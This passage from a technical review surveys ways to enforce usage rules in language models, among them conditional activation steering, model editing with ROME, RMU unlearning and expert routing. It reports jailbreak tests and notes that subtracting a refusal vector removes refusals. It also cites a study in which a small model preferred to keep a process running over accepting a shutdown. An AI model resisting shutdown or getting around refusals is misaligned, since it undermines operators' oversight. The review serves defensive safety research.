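| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

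The condition removed nearly all of the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. On Danube the refusal vector was already weak, which a condition cannot fix. The harmless prompts were an easy test, though, because they came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector, and few of them sound dangerous the way XSTest questions do.

### Combining conditions

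A rule can test several condition vectors, each with its own threshold and possibly at its own layer. To refuse both hate speech and legal advice, the switch becomes

f = 1 if s_hate > θ_hate or s_legal > θ_legal, and 0 otherwise.

Replacing "or" with "and" gives a rule that fires only when both tests succeed. Reversing a comparison gives "not", which Lee and colleagues used to confine a model to one subject, with rules such as "if the prompt is not about health, refuse". These rules also worked on subjects that weren't used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware. They worked less well when the permitted subject resembled others. For example, it was harder to confine a model to legal opinions than to hate speech.

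The "and" can also hold the staff exception from the example rule, provided that the serving software supplies the user's status.

A steering rule can also grant permission, unlike the rules in Zhang and colleagues' framework, which can only restrict. If the software subtracts v instead of adding it, the model answers requests it would normally refuse. Lee and colleagues combined rules of both types in one model and found that the added refusals often became less effective. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with directions that engineers learn separately and then use together. When two rules fire at once, the model receives the sum of two vectors, and perhaps nobody has tested that sum.

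### The trouble with mathematics

CAST did worse when other researchers tested it on other kinds of harmless prompt. Sheng and colleagues applied it to three models, all of which scored 0% on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder problem set. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same result in *ALTSTEER*, where CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 74.6% to 0.4%.

Kwon and colleagues traced the failure to the threshold. They plotted the condition scores and found many maths problems on the harmful side. The search had picked a threshold that separates harmful prompts from the harmless examples it was given, and that threshold may not correctly classify prompts unlike either.

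Both groups were testing CAST as a rival to their own methods, and a more careful setup might have done better. Setup can make a large difference, as two papers with several authors in common show. On Gemma-2-9B, CAST stopped 91% of attempts with a role-play jailbreak called AIM in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but only 8% in *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The unsteered model stopped almost none in either paper, so the attack prompts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. An operator installing such a rule would have to make the same setup choices and test the rule on the full range of work the model does.

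### Strength that adapts to the request

Zhao and colleagues replace the on-off switch with a strength calculated for each request. They noticed that jailbreaks whose activations lie further from refusal need a harder push, in a nearly linear relationship. Their update adds two vectors:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c.

The vector v_r points towards refusal and v_c towards compliance. The strength of v_r is λ_r = w p + b, where p is the activation's position along the refusal direction and w and b are fitted in advance. For example, with w = −0.1 and b = 0.1, a request at p = −2 gets a strength of 0.3 and one at p = −5 gets 0.6. A similar formula sets λ_c, the strength of v_c, using a direction that separates harmless requests from harmful ones, so that a harmless request gets a push towards compliance that offsets the push towards refusal.

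On Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 41% to 92%, averaged over seven kinds of attack. The share of borderline but safe questions that the model answered fell from 95% to 91%. The main tests of usefulness covered these borderline questions and general instructions. When Kwon and colleagues also tested mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell by only three points, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82.9% to 7.4%.

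### A learned switch

*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, a system with a more elaborate condition for intervening. Two small neural networks read the model's activations. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two and intervenes if the product exceeds 0.5. If the estimates are 0.9 for harm and 0.2 for compliance, the product is 0.18, and the system doesn't intervene because the model will probably refuse anyway. The compliance estimate improves after the model has produced a few tokens, so the system waits for three.

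SafeSwitch adds a set of trained weights to the model's last step, the unembedding, which makes the words of a refusal more likely. It leaves the activations as they are, so it is not activation steering in the strict sense, but is close to the methods that switch parts of a model on and off.

SafeSwitch reduced the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 58.1% to 6.6%. The share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model handled properly also fell, from 73.5% to 62.5%. With the refusal weights always on, it handled only 36.5% of these requests properly, so turning the weights on selectively avoided most of the loss.

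The safety result is partly due to the training data, because Han and colleagues trained the refusal weights on answers to instructions from the same two benchmarks they used for testing. When they trained only on the other benchmark, the model complied with 29.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, which is still half the original figure. This result is a better guide to how the rule would work on requests its developer did not foresee.

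### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, has no switch or threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh.

The matrix has to meet two demands. For harmless activations, Δh should be zero, so that nothing changes. For harmful ones it should equal the refusal vector v. To meet the first demand, Sheng and colleagues collect many harmless activations and find the directions that these activations do not use, which mathematicians call the null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. A second matrix, Δ̃, then turns what is left of a harmful activation into the refusal vector. The full update is

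h′ = h + λ Δ̃ P h.

In two dimensions, suppose all harmless activations lie on the horizontal axis, such as (5, 0) and (3, 0). Then P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. A harmless (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), so the update adds nothing. A harmful (4, 2) becomes (0, 2), which Δ̃ turns into v = (−1, 4). A new harmless request at (5, 0.1) isn't exactly on the axis, so the update adds a twentieth of v, or (−0.05, 0.2), which would probably make no difference.

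Real harmless activations have at least a small component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions where these components are smallest as empty. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only requests that resemble the harmless sample.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 21% to 97%. The share of XSTest questions answered fell slightly, from 97.2% to 95.6%, as did accuracy on GSM8K, from 96% to 95%. Sheng and colleagues had not established whether the method works on larger models or on large reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

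AlphaSteer is harder to audit than CAST because it combines the condition and the action in one matrix, leaving no separate decision to apply the rule that could be logged. The operator could log the length of the added vector, but would then have to choose a threshold after all.

### Steering towards a better refusal

A bare "I can't help with that" is of little use to a locked-out administrator. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to make the model refuse and then suggest something safe. This requires a second direction in addition to the one for refusal. To find it, they ask a model to refuse the same harmful requests in two styles, one with an explanation and an alternative and one without, and take the difference between the mean activations for the two styles. They then remove the part of this vector that points towards refusal, so that they can adjust the two directions separately.

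The strengths change as the answer proceeds. At token i of at most T tokens they are

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) × (1 − √(i/T)) and λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) × (1 + √(i/T)).

With T = 512, at token 128 the push towards refusal has fallen to half its initial strength and the push towards an alternative has risen by half.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful requests that got a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of alternatives that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Alternatives also became much more common, so the share of all answers with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. On Qwen2.5-7B, which already tends to offer alternatives, the method did not increase the share of safe ones.

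ALTSTEER steers the model if the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction, averaged across all layers, is above zero. It therefore detects whether the model is already inclined to refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, this condition flagged 76.5% of harmful requests, and 96% of the requests it flagged were harmful. The harmful requests it missed are probably those the model was about to answer, which are the ones an operator worries about most. ALTSTEER improves refusals the model would give anyway, but it does little to make the model refuse more requests.

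Kwon and colleagues ran four of these methods, not including AlphaSteer, on the same two models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset the model refused, the percentage of XSTest questions it answered, and its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | Llama: harmful refused | Llama: XSTest answered | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: harmful refused | Qwen: XSTest answered | Qwen: GSM8K |
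|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.9 | 93.6 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 96.8 | 82.9 |
| CAST | 83.2 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 86.1 | 93.2 | 1.1 |
| AdaSteer | 75.2 | 94.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 90.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 88.8 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 73.8 | 93.6 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 95.2 | 83.2 |

CAST and SafeSwitch, the two methods that clearly increased refusals, both made the models less useful, but in different ways. SafeSwitch did not affect performance on mathematics, but it made the models refuse many safe questions that sound dangerous. AdaSteer and ALTSTEER hardly changed the refusal rate on these requests, most of which the models already refused.

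### Fixing a feature at a set value

A rule can also steer with a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow, the software computes all the feature values for an activation, replaces one of them with a fixed number k, and converts the features back into an activation. It also adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that this error does not harm the model. Most terms cancel, and what remains is

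h′ = h + (k − z)d,

where z is the feature's natural value and d is its direction. This is ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the input.

The choice of k strongly affects harmless requests. Suppose an operator sets a feature for break-in techniques to k = 0. On most prompts the feature is already inactive (z = 0), so nothing changes. The side effects occur on prompts where the feature is active for a good reason, such as ordinary security work. If the operator instead sets a refusal feature to a high value, this pushes the model toward refusing every request, as an unconditional refusal vector does. Jørgensen and Hansen used values between 100 and 575 and applied them at every token.

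They measure success with the score from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept that the steering should add, such as baseball. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The score is zero if any rating is zero, as when an answer discusses baseball but ignores the instruction.

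The AxBench score reflects some damage to the model's fluency and its ability to follow short instructions, but it does not cover mathematics or factual knowledge. A feature can therefore score well and still cause the kind of collapse that CAST did. An operator would have to measure that damage separately for each feature and each value of k.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, concluded that prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, worked much better than sparse autoencoders or fine-tuning, and that even simple baselines beat the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen later suspected that the autoencoders' features had the wrong labels, because language models had written the labels without checking what the features do. So they matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer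 sites. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, where *AxBench* had used one strength for all of them. With these changes the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains an adapter, but prompting was still better.

The improvement may not help an operator with a written policy. Jørgensen and Hansen first discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. Their result shows that well-chosen features steer well, but an operator has to start from the concept in the policy, which may have no good feature.

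Results from getting a model to mention baseball may also not apply well to refusals. Developers train models to follow instructions, and in *AxBench* nobody is trying to make the model ignore them. In tests of refusal, steering has done better than prompting. Lee and colleagues found that CAST confined a model to one subject more effectively than a prompt did for most of the subjects they tried. In Han and colleagues' tests, a safety prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests only from 58.1% to 49.4%, and it caused about as many false refusals as SafeSwitch did. Both teams were testing their own steering methods and chose the prompts themselves, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

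In a method by Shi and colleagues, an operator describes the desired behaviour in words, such as "Be concise and harmless", and a separate network rewrites the model's activation to fit. The network, trained on about 270,000 examples, moves the activation partway towards random noise and then back again, guided by the new description. The same network handles every description, so the operator can put two requirements in one sentence instead of adding separate vectors. On a test of personality traits, the method beat the other steering methods on all three models tested, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. However, the score excludes answers below a minimum level of coherence, so it would not fully reflect any damage to the text.

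### Checking each intervention before using it

Averages also hide differences between prompts. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that a steering vector's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) gives this finding as a reason to test each intervention before accepting it.

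In the September 2026 study, a very small model reads descriptions of someone shutting down a process and chooses between two options, A and B. One accepts the shutdown, and the other keeps the process running. Davaripour derives the steering direction from gradients, which show how a small change in each activation would alter the model's preference between the options.

A classifier first checks whether the prompt is about a shutdown. If it is, and the model's answer would keep the process running, the software tries strengths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 times the length of the activation, in that order. It accepts the smallest one that switches the answer to "stop" without moving much probability away from A and B. If none succeeds, the software keeps the original answer.

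On the test set, the classifier detected 72 of 96 shutdown scenarios. Each scenario appeared twice, once with each order of the options, and in 84 of these cases the model preferred to keep the process running. Steering changed the model's preference in two of the 84. In both, the model had already accepted the shutdown when the options were in the other order, so the method mostly corrected an inconsistency.

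The answer did not change in any of the 192 control cases, which had nothing to do with shutdowns. This is only limited reassurance, because the classifier had excluded all but 16 of them from steering.

Choosing the smallest sufficient strength limits side effects, and the check blocks a push in the wrong direction. Both require software that can immediately detect whether the intervention worked, which is easy when the answer is a single letter. For a refusal in free text, the software would need another classifier to evaluate each attempt, and the model might have to begin its answer six times.

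## Can a rule be written into the model's weights?

A developer can write a rule into a model's weights, and every later answer comes from the changed model. Researchers have changed weights to edit single facts, degrade a model's knowledge of a whole subject, and train in a rule whose strength an operator can adjust. The changes often affect more or less than the developer intended.

### Editing a single fact

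GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that can make the model answer "Paris" instead.

ROME relies on an assumption about where a model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues tested this assumption with a procedure called causal tracing, running the model on 1,000 factual statements in three ways. First they ran it normally. Then they added random noise to the embedding of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one intermediate result to its normal value. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6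 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention contribution.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table that takes in a vector representing the subject and returns a vector representing facts about it. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could hold any fact, so ROME edits only one of them.

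An MLP has two weight matrices. The first helps to compute a key k from the subject, and the second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk. To change a fact, the engineer picks a new value v\* for the subject's key k\* and replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The new matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change in the outputs for those keys small. The added term is "rank-one", meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers.

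Meng and colleagues compute k\* by averaging the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. They find v\* by searching for a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer. The search penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, C has no effect, and W returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is (2, 0) and its new value is (2, 3). The formula then adds 1.5 times the first number of any key to the second number of its value. The edited W still returns (0, 1) for an unrelated key, (0, 1), but it now returns (1, 2.5) for a key that overlaps with the Space Needle's, such as (1, 1) for another Seattle landmark.

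### Where a fact is and where to edit it

It seems natural to edit a fact in the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact separately, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and compared the results. They measured an edit's success as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

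(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.90.

Causal tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to other layers still changed them.

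One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Because ROME succeeds at so many layers, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and models. Of the other tasks they tried, which included erasing a fact, tracing was most informative in one designed to resemble the tracing procedure, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more to the edit's success.

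A plausible explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edited layer can add a signal for "Paris" that outweighs the signal for "Seattle" from other layers. The weights that produced "Seattle" may then still be in place. This matters if a developer has promised to delete information, but not if they only want the model to give a different answer.

### How well edits hold up

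Edits do worse when the test resembles real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scores the same edits in two ways. In the usual scoring, the tester supplies the correct answer up to each token and checks whether the model predicts that token. In the realistic scoring, the model must write the answer without this help. The table gives the success rate (%) on QAEdit, a question-answering test, for the questions used in the edits and reworded versions of them. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that edits several layers, and MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes.

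| Method | Edited question, usual scoring | Edited question, realistic scoring | Reworded question, usual scoring | Reworded question, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 74.4 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 79.1 | 45.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 32.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 | 96.6 | 56.0 |

Under realistic scoring, ROME did better on CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built, with 83.6% on edited questions. No method got much beyond 60% on QAEdit, and a policy rule that works 60% of the time is of little use. Each edit in this comparison started from a fresh copy of the model, so the figures do not include interference between edits.

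The two-number example shows how edits can interfere. Suppose the engineer repairs the second landmark with another edit, so that (1, 1) returns (1, 1) again. The Space Needle's key now returns (2, 1.5), so half of the first edit is gone. The unrelated key (0, 1), which the first edit had not changed, now returns (0, 0.25). Real keys have thousands of numbers and can overlap much less, and C limits the damage further. Still, every edit to a layer adds another term to the same matrix, and the errors can build up until they affect facts nobody meant to change, or the model's general ability.

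Editing one fact also does not update the facts that follow from it. Meng and colleagues note that edits work in only one direction, so changing the location the model gives for the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for a landmark in Seattle. Changing that answer takes a second edit. They present ROME as a way to change one fact at a time.

A policy rule also differs in kind from a fact about a building. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It uses the phrase that describes an action as the subject and edits a default layer without causal tracing. Skipping the tracing seems reasonable given the findings of Hase and colleagues. Each edit attaches a new judgement to one phrase. The example rule against giving working instructions for breaking into computer systems would have to cover thousands of techniques and ways of asking about them,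 so an engineer could not write it as a list of edits.

An auditor may be able to detect an edit of this kind. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the rank-one form of ROME's update, and the edited relation, such as a building's location, from the altered weights. A buyer who suspects that a supplier has altered a model could use such a method to look for changes that ordinary test questions would not reveal.

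### Unlearning a subject

Unlearning can cover a whole subject instead of one fact. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for reducing that knowledge in a model. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material but leave that material out, to avoid giving attackers a manual. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

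The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model further on two sets of text. The forget set contains hazardous material and the retain set contains ordinary text. RMU picks a layer, draws a random direction u that stays the same throughout training, and minimises a loss with two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖h′ − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text,

L_retain = average of ‖h′ − h‖² over the tokens of ordinary text,

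L = L_forget + β · L_retain.

Here h′ is the activation in the model being trained, h is the activation in the original model, c sets how far to push, and β sets the relative weight of the two aims.

For example, let c·u = (3, 4). A hazardous token with activation (1, 0) adds (1 − 3)² + (0 − 4)² = 20 to the forget loss, so training moves the activation towards (3, 4), whatever the token means. An ordinary token whose activation has drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5) adds 0.25 to the retain loss. Multiplying by β = 100 raises this to 25, so training pulls the activation back. Li and colleagues found that large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process hazardous text. RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

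This resembles the conditional steering of the previous section, except that the network produces the push when it processes hazardous text. There is no threshold for an operator to adjust later and no separate decision to log.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as forget sets, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

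| Model | Biosecurity, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Each model kept between 11% and 21% of its advantage over guessing. Three earlier unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr left much more of the hazardous knowledge in place and lowered the model's MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

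The MMLU average fell only slightly, but scores on the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security dropped sharply, although college biology and college computer science held up. One cause is that Wikipedia text gives the model little information during training about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets on biology and computing, but the method worked better without them, because training on text so close to the forget set tended to make the model relearn the hazardous knowledge.

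Li and colleagues also tried to recover the unlearned knowledge. Linear probes trained on the activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that searches for a string of text to unlock an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after unlearning it produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the attack was tested on only one question from each of the two subjects. They suggest that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

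These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026. The lack of precision was still a research problem at the end of 2025. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations regardless of the features they contain. Hazardous and harmless knowledge share parts of the activations, so a push in a random direction affects both. The paper proposes disturbing only selected features.

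### Removing information and preventing an output

People use "unlearning" for two different aims, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call removal and suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removal means that certain training data no longer influence the weights, and suppression means that the model does not produce certain outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

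Suppressing an output can leave the information in the weights, where a different prompt may bring it out. Their definition of suppression covers model editing and further training as well as output filters, because all of these start from a model that has already learned from the data. ROME and RMU therefore count as suppression. If a law requires a company to delete someone's data from a model, a lower test score may not be enough to comply.

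The straightforward way to remove data is to delete it from the training set and train a new model. For a large model this is often too expensive. It also doesn't guarantee anything about the outputs, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with permissive licences. The training set had no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse pictures, but it did have personal photographs, some from Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model trained without a person's medical details may infer them from data on similar people and from what a user types about the person.

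Deciding what to remove is also hard. Someone who has learned high-school chemistry can derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but removing high-school chemistry would ruin the model for most purposes. The example rule has the same problem, because writing a break-in script takes mostly ordinary knowledge of networks, logins and programming. A developer might delete every hacking tutorial and still have a model that can write the script.

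A user can also restore the missing information by pasting a document on the unlearned subject into the prompt, and the model may then reason about the subject as well as it did before unlearning. An answer can also be harmless by itself but useful to someone who already has the rest of the information. For example, a would-be poisoner with a recipe may need only an explanation of one reaction. No change to the weights can enable the model to distinguish this person from a chemistry student who asks the same question.

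Li and colleagues made the strongest case for unlearning some months before this critique. They argue that a model trained to refuse, the usual alternative, still has the knowledge, so anyone who finds a working jailbreak can get it. If unlearning has worked, a jailbreak yields nothing useful. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also repeat the unlearning after each round of training, just before it makes the model available. Li and colleagues present unlearning as one protection among several and do not promise that it is complete.

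Much of this is compatible with the critique by Bogen and colleagues, who accept that unlearning can make some harmful outputs less likely and object mainly to the claim that it makes a model comply with a policy. The two papers differ more on how much the reduction is worth, which depends on what the attacker lacks. A model that has lost a fact gives less help to an attacker who lacks that fact, but it may give as much help as before to an attacker who has the documents and can't follow them, because the attacker can supply them to the model. WMDP can't be used to determine which case is more common, because it consists of multiple-choice questions with no documents supplied.

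Unlearning is probably better suited to obscure laboratory methods than to computer break-ins, because so much of the material on break-ins is public and has legitimate uses. But even for biology, Bogen and colleagues cite work in which further training on unrelated, harmless text restored the unlearned abilities. They do not expect the technical methods to improve much soon.

### A rule with adjustable strength

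Developers can also include a rule in training from the start. The usual way is to add a penalty for breaking it:

L = L_task + λ · L_rule,

where L_task measures errors on the task, L_rule measures violations of the rule, and λ sets how much the rule counts. The developer has to choose λ before training and train again to change it.

Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, removed this restriction with a method called DeepCTRL. The model has two encoders, which are networks that turn the input into a vector. The data encoder produces a vector z_d and the rule encoder produces z_r. The model scales them by 1 − α and α, joins them end to end, and passes the result to a final network that makes the prediction. Training minimises

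L = E[α · L_rule + ρ(1 − α) · L_task],

where E is the average over randomly drawn values of α between 0 and 1. The number ρ is the ratio of the two losses before training, which prevents the larger one from dominating. When α is near 1, training mostly rewards obeying the rule and the prediction depends mostly on the rule encoder. When it is near 0, the data count most. Most of the draws are close to one of these extremes, so the two encoders learn distinct things. After training, the user can set α to any value without changing the weights.

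Seo and colleagues tested this on a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can only fall. The rule loss is how much more energy the predicted next state has than the current one, or zero if it has less. With the ordinary penalty, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of predictions that obeyed the rule from 0.7 to 0.9 but did not make predictions more accurate. Each value of λ also required a new model. A single DeepCTRL model could obey the rule more often than any of these models, and its best predictions were at least as accurate as theirs.

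Training can't follow many rules directly because they aren't smooth formulas. For these rules, DeepCTRL changes the input slightly and checks whether the prediction moves in the direction the rule requires. Seo and Arik (2022) describe a medical use in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The model predicted heart disease, and the rule was that higher blood pressure means higher risk. Training penalizes the model if raising a patient's blood pressure in the input lowers the predicted risk.

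The original training data contained many patients who did not fit the rule, and on these data a larger α made the predictions worse. Seo and Arik then applied the trained model to new groups of patients. In a group where most patients fitted the rule, the error fell steadily as α rose. In two groups where fewer did, an intermediate α worked best. A hospital could therefore adapt the model to its own patients by changing α, provided it has enough past cases to find the right value.

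These experiments used small networks that predict numbers or categories. To use the same loss for the example rule, a developer would need a function that scores the extent to which an answer gives break-in instructions. That function would have to be another classifier, with its own threshold and mistakes, and the model would learn the rule as that classifier applies it. DeepCTRL lets developers adjust a rule's strength, but it doesn't make a vague condition precise.

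### The exception for security staff

The example rule exempts verified security staff, but the model uses the same weights for staff and strangers. A model with weights θ assigns a probability P_θ(y | x) to each possible answer y given a text x. Editing or unlearning replaces θ with some θ′, which may make the model's answers much safer, but a staff member and a stranger who send the same text x still get the same probabilities.

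With RMU, the staff would lose access to knowledge they need for their work. The fall in computer security scores suggests they would also lose access to some harmless knowledge. The model might give a confused or wrong answer instead of a proper refusal, and a locked-out administrator would have no way to tell that a policy was the cause.

Li and colleagues propose keeping two versions of the model, the unlearned one for ordinary users and the original for approved users such as security professionals and virologists. They compare this to OpenAI's practice of giving some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. The provider then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend, which is harder for a public service than for a company that has a record of its own security staff.

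This solution moves the exact part of the rule out of the weights and into the software that chooses a model for each request. When several unlearned subjects have different lists of exempt users, each further subject can double the number of model versions needed, as each further domain does with Tiwari and colleagues' access lists. Giving the security staff the original model, with nothing unlearned, would also give them access to hazardous biology.

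DeepCTRL suggests a way to use a single set of weights. The serving software could set α close to 0 for verified staff and close to 1 for everyone else, and the user's text could not change it. Seo and colleagues did not design the method for access control, though, and α shifts the balance between two learned tendencies without guaranteeing that either prevails. The model might still give a stranger the script at α = 1 or refuse a member of staff at α = 0.

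## Can a rule switch parts of a model on or off?

A rule can switch parts of a model on or off for each request if the developer built the model with separable parts. The serving software looks up the user's status and decides which parts run, so it can apply the staff exception exactly. It is much harder to make sure a restricted ability exists only in the parts the software switches off.

### One expert for each set of documents

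Tiwari and colleagues require that an answer depend only on training data the user is allowed to see. This requirement also covers where the answer ends, since that could reveal something about a forbidden document.

They freeze the weights of GPT-2 or OPT, two openly available language models trained on public text. Then they insert a small adapter before the MLP in every layer and train a separate set of adapters, called an expert, for each domain, such as one code repository. Data from one repository therefore changes only the weights of that repository's expert.

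Keeping the experts apart is not enough, because the software must also choose among the experts that a user may use. If a gating function had learned from every repository, its choice among the permitted experts could depend on the forbidden ones, and the answer would carry a trace of them. Tiwari and colleagues therefore calculate the choice from permitted domains only. In one version, the software converts a sample of the user's text into a vector and compares it with a stored vector for each permitted domain. The score for domain n is

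φ_n + λS_n,

where φ_n measures the similarity of the two vectors, S_n is the domain's share of all the training samples that this user may access, and λ sets how much that share counts. Suppose a user may access two repositories with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 and shares of 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = 0.4, the scores are 0.64 and 0.86. The second repository wins although it is less similar, because its expert has had much more training. The software runs the three experts with the highest scores and averages their predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the text so far more accurately.

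The tests used 50 Reddit forums and 79 GitHub repositories as domains, with randomly chosen access lists. Tiwari and colleagues report accuracy as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Compared with the model trained only on public text, perplexity was 11.5% lower with one permitted forum and 38% lower with all 50. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 50 forums, with no access control, lowered it by 48%. For code, permitting every repository lowered perplexity by 44 to 62%, depending on the programming language, against about 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. So even a user with access to every domain gets somewhat worse predictions than from an unrestricted model.

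The reported overhead is at most 1.9% more time and 13% more memory per GPU, but this is with three experts running in parallel on three GPUs, so the hardware needed is closer to triple. Merging the three experts into one before running them avoids this, but reduces the gain from 38% to 29%. The time measurements also used a sample of 100 tokens to choose experts, while the accuracy tests used 10,000 by default, so one setup may not achieve both sets of figures.

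*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions two related systems. AdapterSwap (2024) has an adapter for each domain and restricts which adapters the software can retrieve for a request. FlexOlmo (2025) is a mixture-of-experts model with independently trained modules that an operator can include or leave out.

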